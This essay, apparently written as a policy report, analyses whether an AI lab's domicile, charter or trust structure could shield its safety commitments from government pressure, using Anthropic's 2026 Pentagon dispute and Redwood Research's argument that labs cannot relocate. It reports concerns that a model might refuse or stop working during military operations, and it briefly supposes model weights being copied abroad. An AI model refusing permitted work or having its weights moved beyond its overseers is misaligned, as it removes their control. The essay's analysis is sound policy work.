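# Corporate domicile and legal structure as protection for an AI lab's safety commitments

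## What would a lab's legal structure protect, and from whom?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the AI company Anthropic three days to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Only one of those labels has so far survived in court.

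Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, so its dispute was with its own government. That makes it a practical question whether an AI developer could arrange its legal structure so that its home government (the government of the country where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and its main assets) has less power to make it break a promise about safety. The developer might incorporate abroad, put its models in a foreign subsidiary, write the promise into its charter, or give a trust control of its board. All of these have drawbacks, partly because a company that its own government cannot compel is also harder for the public to hold to account.

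### What counts as a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a developer's stated limit on what it will build, release or allow its models to be used for. These limits vary considerably in how binding they are.

Some of a lab's safety commitments restrict its customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy that Anthropic applied to military customers. It was looser than the commercial policy and permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out the two uses at the centre of the dispute. These restrictions are only contract terms, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

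Other commitments set conditions on training or releasing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 and revised several times since, sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models grow more capable. A lab can also choose to release a model narrowly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy it for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic writes its published policies and can rewrite them, but they now have limited legal backing. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and provides for civil penalties if they fail to follow it, though it leaves much of the content to them.

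A developer can also refuse to weaken the safeguards inside its product. The best-known refusals involve encryption. In 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said publicly that Signal would leave Sweden rather than comply with a proposed law that would require it to weaken its encryption. No contract or statute obliged Signal to keep to that statement. In an AI model, the equivalent safeguards would be the training that shapes how it behaves and the filters that monitor its use. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

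Apart from the small part that statute covers, these promises last as long as the people who control the company want to keep them and can afford to. Legal structure affects who those people are, who can replace them and who can give them orders.

### Coercion, regulation and a customer's choice

A government can hurt a lab without attacking its safety commitments. Coercion here means using legal orders, penalties or the withdrawal of benefits to make a developer drop a safety commitment. Regulation applies a general rule to everyone in the same position. A customer that buys elsewhere because it dislikes a supplier's terms is neither coercing nor regulating the supplier.

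A lab has no good claim to protection from a buyer who cancels a contract over the lab's terms. Restrictions on how a buyer may use a technology are extremely common, as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out. A buyer who dislikes them can look for another seller, and the Pentagon did so at once, signing with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, treated the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude. Losing an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years is painful for Anthropic, but it is an ordinary risk of insisting on terms.

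The government's motive can undermine even this easy case. At a hearing, government counsel would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Lin thought it clearly would.

A blacklisting that follows public criticism is harder to classify, because several measures tend to arrive together. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services, a purchasing rule that applied to all suppliers. On February 27, the day after Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Chatham House called this a death sentence for any company that relies on Amazon for cloud storage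 or Nvidia for chips. Lin held that the government had gone beyond its powers as a customer and was acting as a sovereign, since the measures reached private dealings and made a public example of a critic. The government's own lawyer partly conceded this, saying that a ban across the board was "getting more into regulatory framework", according to the legal publication Lawfare.

The formal designation was narrower. It kept Anthropic out of procurements for national security systems, and a government's decision about what goes into its own weapons and intelligence networks looks much more like purchasing. The judges disagreed about motive. Lin found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a parallel designation under a different statute, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. According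 to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that over-constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A government that honestly fears its tools will stop working has a buyer's reason to exclude them, but that reason doesn't justify forbidding a caterer with an army contract from using Claude to write menus. That wider ban is coercion whichever court is right about the designation.

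Suppose Congress passed a licensing statute that required every developer above a certain size to get permission before releasing a model. This might hurt a lab far more than losing a contract, but it would still be regulation rather than coercion, because legislators would have voted for it, competitors would be under the same duty, and courts could review how officials applied it. The same is true even of a statute that a safety-minded lab would hate, such as one requiring every AI supplier to accept all lawful military uses. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, sets out the principle in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. Firms generally have wide latitude over their terms of sale, but citizens have given the state an effective monopoly on violence, and only the democratic process decides how the state may use it. Froman is just as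 worried about what a government might do with unfettered models. Licensing can still become coercion if officials are free to refuse one disfavoured company without giving reasons.

A legal structure that puts a lab beyond the reach of a vindictive order does the same for a fair licensing law, because company law provides no way to separate the two.

### The parts of a company group

A large developer is rarely a single company in a single place. The diagram shows an invented group spread over three countries.

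```
TRUST (Country A)
  trustees choose some of the parent's directors
     |
PARENT COMPANY
  domicile: Country A       headquarters: Country B
  charter: states its purpose and its directors' duties
     |
     +-- SUBSIDIARY 1 (Country B)
     |     employs the researchers
     |
     +-- SUBSIDIARY 2 (Country C)
           runs the data centre and stores the model weights
```

The parent company's domicile is the country or state under whose law it exists as a company. That law governs matters such as how directors take office and what they owe to stockholders. The headquarters is where the managers work, and it can be somewhere else. Anthropic, like many other companies, is a Delaware company run from California. Assets also have their own locations. For an AI lab, the important assets are the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them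 run it) and the compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models).

A subsidiary is a separate legal company that a parent company owns or controls. It signs its own contracts and has its own directors, but the parent can normally replace those directors, which limits the subsidiary's independence. The charter is the parent's founding document. In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, the charter names a public purpose that directors must balance against profit. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for the benefit of certain people or, in a purpose trust, to achieve a stated aim. If the trustees can choose a company's directors, as they can at Anthropic, they have influence over the company without needing to own most of it.

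### Four shields and how to test them

The argument for foreign domicile is that a government has less authority over a company formed under another country's law. A more modest proposal keeps the parent company where it is and gives a foreign subsidiary the weights, or the power to decide about them. Froman describes a similar arrangement, Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon still owns but which has a European board and European employees and operates only on European soil. The hope is that a charter would let directors answer a government demand by pointing to a legal duty to refuse, and that a trust would leave the final say with people chosen by neither investors nor officials.

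Changing a lab's domicile or legal structure can protect it only if the government's power depends on what the company has changed. Lawyers use the term "connecting factor" for the fact that brings a company under a government's power. It may be incorporation, staff, servers, suppliers or customers, and changing one of these does not change the others. The Pentagon's letter to Anthropic covered the products of the company and of its subsidiaries and affiliates, so selling the same model through a Swiss or Irish subsidiary would not have helped.

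Moving abroad might even make matters worse, because an American lab could lose some of its legal protection against the US government. Congress wrote one of the two supply-chain laws in 2010 out of concern about a globalised technology industry, and until 2026 the government had applied such labels to firms like China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky. Lin remarked that the law omits the usual advance hearing for excluded contractors, presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. Foreign companies do sometimes have recourse. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had infringed a protected interest of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, by listing it as a Chinese military company. But the court found only procedural errors and left the listing in force, whereas Lin struck down Anthropic's designation, partly on free-speech grounds.

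The protection also depends on whether the government can still reach the lab's people and assets. A lab can change where it is incorporated much faster than it can move its research staff. By Froman's figures, the United States hosts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 percent, and all other countries the remaining 10. A lab that registered abroad but kept renting American data centres would still have its most valuable property in the United States.

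Finally, a safety commitment can fail unnoticed, through a secret order or a customer who ignores the terms. Anthropic could not see the prompts that the department typed into Claude, so it had no direct way to know whether the military was respecting the company's two prohibitions. Outsiders know even less, and a structure that moves decisions to a foreign board or a private trust may further reduce what they can learn. The public could then go on trusting a promise that the company had already given up.

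### Protection from investors is a different thing

Most charters and trusts of this kind are meant to limit pressure from investors. A public benefit charter lets directors turn down profitable business without breaching their duty to stockholders, and a trust that elects directors stops stockholders from installing a more compliant board. Neither was designed to resist demands from a defence ministry. A legal order binds the company no matter who chose its directors, and a duty to weigh a public purpose against profit doesn't allow them to disobey the law.

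The two kinds of pressure overlap, because much of what a government can do to a lab costs it money. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns, all before a planned public offering. Directors who answered only to stockholders might well have given in then, without a further order from Washington. A charter or trust can help a board withstand losses on that scale, provided the government does no more than impose such losses. But Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, and it would make little difference who had elected the board if he issued such an order.

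## What can a home government do to a lab that refuses?

Until late 2025 the US government treated Anthropic as an unusually trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included its two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no documented supply-chain concerns about the company in those years.

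### From contract talks to a blacklisting

The dispute began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, a platform on which the Pentagon wanted to deploy Claude. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei based his case largely on the model's capabilities and limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

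On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security. The first threat implies that the tool is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without, a contradiction Lin later pointed out.

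Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth posted his ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

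Agencies started to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, GSA suspended it, and within a week the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. The risk assessment that was supposed to justify these actions, a four-page memo by Michael, is dated March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

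The posts alone did a good deal of damage. Defence contractors began looking for ways to end their dependence on Claude, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

### Why two statutes led to two courts

The notice came in two letters, each relying on a different law, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (Wiley Connect).

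One letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the 2010 law, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems over a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The law does not send challenges to a special court, so Anthropic sued in the federal district court in northern California. The law restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but Lawfare identified several ways around this. In this case, government lawyers filed their entire record on the public docket.

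The other letter cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, the risk can come from "any person", and the list of forbidden acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, except in urgent cases. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear a challenge. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier has 60 days to petition that court.

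Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, so two courts judged much the same events under different definitions. A victory in one court could not lift the exclusion under review in the other. A government with several overlapping powers can therefore lose on one and still rely on the others.

### Judge Lin's injunction and ruling

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked both social media orders and the § 3252 designation but left the department free to stop using Claude by any lawful route. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay, and on April 3 GSA restored Anthropic's products. Government lawyers had conceded that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect, they accepted that military contractors could use Claude for other work. A contractor could also use it, under a general licence, to write software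 for a national security system, unless the department separately objected.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She applied a standard test for retaliation to the free-speech claim, which required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The proof of motive came from the government's own papers, where Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused the clause without public comment, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

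She also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. A hearing could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version before approving it. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

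The designation failed under § 3252 as well. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

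Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, finding that the company had not done enough to show that the President lacked any constitutional power to issue his order to the agencies. The order failed because it was retaliatory, which leaves open what a president could do with a similar order that was not.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation in an opinion that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined.

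The decision depends heavily on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" a function to mean only declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. These definitions make a supplier's motives irrelevant. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

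The majority had some factual support. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use. The absence of a back door didn't persuade the majority either, because the department needs new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

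The majority held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because the department had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent entirely on the statute. She noted that "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, deliberately subversive acts. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would know it could receive the same label if it refused the secretary's terms.

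The difference between the statutes explains how both courts could be right about the label, and the majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But that difference doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. The sequence of events supports the majority, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without punishment and the government acted only after the company refused the clause. However, government lawyers had told Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model whatever its contract rights were. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have protected itself by accepting the clause on February 27. If that is true, the refusal can't have been the only cause.

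The majority's definition of "manipulate" may matter more for safety commitments in general than the free-speech dispute. Every careful lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and under this definition that training can be enough to exclude the lab from defence work. But the ruling gives the department no power to order the lab to undo the training.

### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), which was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit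 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since the government was expected to appeal as of August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

Anthropic's wins rested on constitutional and administrative law, not on its corporate form. Lin relied on the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment and the statutes that govern how agencies act, and an ordinary corporation with the same facts could have won on those grounds. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) cites Delaware's benefit-corporation law once, in its account of the company's mission, and none of its main arguments depends on that law. The company's nationality did help. Lin stressed that Anthropic was a domestic company with a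 large federal business when she held that it deserved a hearing before the government acted.

### The export-control letter of June 12

While both cases were pending, the Commerce Department got faster results with a different power. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies a specific company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Anthropic shut off its two most advanced models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30, and the models returned the next day. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although the President's June order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

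The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations authorize these letters. Commerce usually controls exports by publishing lists of items and destinations. With an is-informed letter, it instead tells a company directly that particular exports carry an unacceptable risk and require a licence. The requirement can take effect at once, without public comment or a change to the published rules. In August 2022, for example, Commerce used such a letter to notify Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

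Export law restricts what foreign persons can receive. These are roughly people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or refugees. Sending controlled technology to a client in Toronto is an export. The law treats releasing it to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco the same way and calls this a deemed export.

A rule about foreigners took the models away from Americans too, presumably because the company had to comply immediately and couldn't check everyone's citizenship. An online service may know a user's email address and payment card, but it rarely knows their citizenship, and one business account can have thousands of employees behind it. AI labs also employ many foreign researchers. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company in this position has little choice but to switch the model off.

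It is doubtful that using a model from abroad counts as an export. When someone in another country sends Claude a question, the model weights stay in the data centre and only text comes back. In 2009 the US Commerce Department advised that a company providing computing power over the internet was not exporting anything merely because the customer was abroad. On that reasoning, a subscription to an AI model is a service, and the export rules cover it only in special cases, such as support for certain weapons programmes. The counterargument is that the regulations treat technology as "released" when a foreign person learns it by inspection, and a capable model can explain how to do something that the rules would forbid an engineer to explain. This seems a reasonable basis for controlling particular answers, but a weak one for controlling all access to a model used mostly to draft emails and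 fix code.

Weights are a simpler case, because sending a copy of the file abroad is clearly a transfer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

An export letter would be harder for a lab to fight than a supply-chain designation. The 2018 export law exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, on which Lin relied when she found the § 3252 designation arbitrary. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company, explaining that when the Act does not apply, a challenger must show an extreme and obvious excess of authority. A lab could still bring constitutional claims, but they take time. Even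 Anthropic's March injunction, which was fast, came 17 days after it sued, and the June letter lasted only 18 days.

Foreign incorporation would offer little protection from US export controls, and might make a lab's position worse. The controls cover goods and technology located in the United States, American technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with it. If an American lab came under a Swiss parent company, it might need a licence to share its research with the parent, because the parent would be a foreign person.

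### Powers the government has kept in reserve

#### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A company that breaks other contracts to comply is immune from damages.

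The act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is less clear whether the government can also change the terms of sale. The regulations generally allow a supplier to reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude for autonomous killing and that its usage policy is one of its established terms. The department could reply that it wants the same Claude Gov model it already has, with two sentences removed from the contract. Because those two limits are only contractual, Anthropic would not have to build anything new.

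An order to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing would be more like the FBI's demand to Apple in 2016. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help investigators get into the gunman's iPhone. Apple argued, partly on free-speech grounds, that the government could not compel it to write code. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on that argument. In a Brooklyn case, another magistrate judge refused a similar request.

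Courts may intervene in a dispute between a lab and its home government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running in wartime, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

The government can also use the act to gather information. In 2023 President Biden used it to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Most of these powers are temporary. The priority and information-gathering provisions expire unless Congress extends them, as it has done repeatedly. The provisions on reviewing foreign investment and the immunity for companies that obey an order are permanent.

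#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

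This makes the act hard to use against an American company with American owners, although the company's foreign investors and customers might give the government grounds to use it. Moving the lab's domicile abroad, under a foreign parent, would give the government much broader grounds, because the lab's offices, bank accounts and chips in the United States would all become property in which a foreigner has an interest.

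TikTok's experience suggests how this might go. In 2020 the Trump administration used the act against TikTok because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. A federal court in Washington blocked the restrictions because the act does not allow the President to regulate the exchange of informational materials. An AI lab might try the same argument about a model's answers. But in 2024 Congress passed a statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The Supreme Court has also limited the emergency act, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that it does not authorise tariffs.

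#### Visas

AI labs recruit worldwide, and many of their researchers need the government's permission to live and work in the United States. Officials can delay or refuse individual visas, usually with little court review. The President can also suspend the entry of classes of foreigners whose presence he finds detrimental to the country. The Supreme Court read that power broadly in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries.

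The government has already used this power against one institution. In June 2025, during a wider dispute with Harvard University, President Trump suspended the entry of foreign students who planned to study there. A federal judge in Boston blocked the measure within weeks, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. The reasoning resembles Lin's, and the evidence was similar too, because officials had been publicly hostile to Harvard. Retaliation would be much harder to prove if visa refusals for one lab's recruits rose slowly and without explanation.

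#### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. A secrecy order can cover an invention made without public money. An inventor also needs a licence to file a patent application abroad first for something invented in the United States, so a foreign head office doesn't exempt work done in California. A lab can avoid much of this by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

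Gag orders on investigations are harder to avoid. The FBI can send communications companies a national security letter demanding certain customer records and forbid them to reveal it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the law that allows this against a free-speech challenge in 2017. Either kind of order can stop a lab from telling the public what it has had to do, though neither makes it abandon a safety commitment.

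#### Ordinary purchasing

The government's power to choose its suppliers may be the hardest for a lab to resist. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may generally decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors. Lin noted that the department could even enforce Hegseth's unlawful ban on dealing with Anthropic by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

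It is still illegal for a government to retaliate against a lab through its purchasing decisions, but the lab has to prove it. Anthropic had two furious social media posts and a memo that complained about the press as evidence. Officials who learn from the case will put less in writing, which will make retaliation harder to prove.

### What each power depends on

The answers below assume a lab that incorporates abroad but keeps its staff, computers and main customers in the United States.

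| Power | Connecting factor | Would foreign incorporation defeat it? | What a court has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supplying products for national security systems | No. A foreign lab might also have weaker rights to a hearing | Lin struck down Anthropic's designation as retaliatory, procedurally unfair and outside the statute |
| Supply-chain exclusion, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Supplying technology to an agency or its contractors | No | The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1; a rehearing request was pending in mid-November |
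| Ordinary purchasing | Wanting the government as a customer | No | *Perkins* gives the government wide freedom to choose suppliers; Lin held that it may not use that freedom to retaliate for speech |
| Export controls and is-informed letters | Technology in or from the United States; access by foreign persons | No. Sharing technology with a foreign parent could itself need a licence | *Changji Esquel* leaves little room for review outside constitutional claims |
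| Defense Production Act | Ability to supply what the government orders, with a business in reach of US enforcement | No | *Youngstown* requires a legal basis for emergency orders; whether priority orders can remove a lab's usage limits is unsettled |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in property, with people or assets under US jurisdiction | No. A foreign parent would make the act easier to use | A court blocked its use against TikTok in 2020; *Learning Resources* ruled out tariffs |
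| Visas | Foreign staff who need to enter or stay in the United States | No | *Trump v. Hawaii* allows broad entry bans; a judge blocked one aimed at Harvard |
| Invention secrecy orders | A US patent application; a separate filing licence covers inventions made in the United States | No, for research done in the United States | Courts have seldom had to consider them |
| Gag orders with national security letters | Holding customer records as a communications provider within US reach | No, if the provider operates in the United States | The Ninth Circuit upheld the system in 2017 |

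## Could a frontier lab move abroad?

Incorporating abroad does not move a lab's people, chips or customers, and most of the US government's powers over the lab attach to these. A lab that wanted to escape those powers would have to move all three as well.

### What each kind of move would change

The easiest way for a lab to move abroad is to change its legal domicile without relocating its staff. A Delaware company can convert itself into a foreign one, or its stockholders can exchange their shares for shares in a new foreign parent. Outside investors might not be able to stop Anthropic from doing this. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote.

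A move on paper changes the law that governs the directors and frees the new parent from some duties that US law places only on American companies, such as certain sanctions rules on business done overseas. The American operating company stays where it was. Taxes may not change much either, because US tax law generally keeps treating a foreign parent as American if the old stockholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group does little real business in its new country.

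Moving the headquarters and staff gives a lab more protection. Managers in London would not need US visas, and an American court would find it harder to jail them for ignoring an order. But some US controls still apply to people abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department told US citizens and permanent residents that they needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, wherever they lived, and some quickly stopped working at Chinese firms. Researchers who moved would also have to take the lab's technology with them, which is an export. The June letter to Anthropic covered the company's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026), so a mostly British research team in London could have lost access to the models it was working on.

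Moving the compute and the weights abroad would reduce Washington's control over the lab the most. US officials cannot directly shut down a data centre in Norway, but they can pressure an American cloud company that owns it, and US export rules still apply to American-designed chips abroad. The lab would also come under a new government, with its own army and intelligence services, which might want the same things from it that the Pentagon wanted.

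The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, a libertarian response to the June letter, recommends moving both domicile and operations. It suggests that AI firms look for a government that will pledge not to interfere, in return for infrastructure investment and a reasonable tax rate. This plan is weak because the lab has the most bargaining power before it invests. Once it has built its data centres in the host country, a later government could break the pledge, leaving the lab exposed to interference again.

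### Why Redwood Research thinks a lab cannot leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes the most detailed case against relocation. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, considers a company that wants to escape US leverage completely and so must move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. It argues that the government would notice the move, would want to stop it and could do so with powers it already has, and that the company could not compete if it left its American assets behind.

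**The government would notice.** Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and Redwood compares the likely reaction to what would happen if news broke that Lockheed Martin was moving to Canada. Chip smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier lab would need to move millions from a small number of large, easily watched buildings. This part of the argument is the least likely to be wrong, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November strengthens it, since a listed company has to tell its investors about major changes.

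Unlike a lab's hardware, the weights are a file that someone could copy abroad. Redwood replies that a highly capable model appearing without a long training run would reveal the theft. That is probably right for a lab that wants to sell the model, but the weights would already be abroad by then.

The US government could block a move with powers it already has. Shipping chips out of the United States is an export even if the lab still owns them, and the President can tighten export controls without asking Congress. He could also freeze the lab's foreign dealings under his emergency economic powers. Banks, shippers and cloud providers that helped the lab would face the same penalties as the lab, so it would have to do almost everything alone.

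The argument from export controls is stronger than the argument from emergency powers. A lab could argue that an American company's decision to leave is not the kind of foreign threat that emergency powers require. Redwood expects courts to read that condition broadly. It also argues that the Supreme Court's decision against President Trump's tariffs doesn't apply, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction. A court might still side with the lab, but the lab's accounts would be frozen and its chips stuck in Indiana or Texas while it waited for a ruling. If it couldn't pay its staff for two months, a later win might not help it much.

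Redwood adds that stopping a lab from leaving is legally much easier than nationalising it. The President generally needs Congress's approval to seize a company, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that once allowed something similar have expired.

**A lab could not compete without its American assets.** Redwood bases this on where the big cloud companies have their AI data centres, but says it found no good estimates of where every lab's compute is. Anthropic's contracts also support this claim. The company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by November, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of its commitments whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). A lab that left the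 country might therefore owe enormous sums for data centres it could no longer use.

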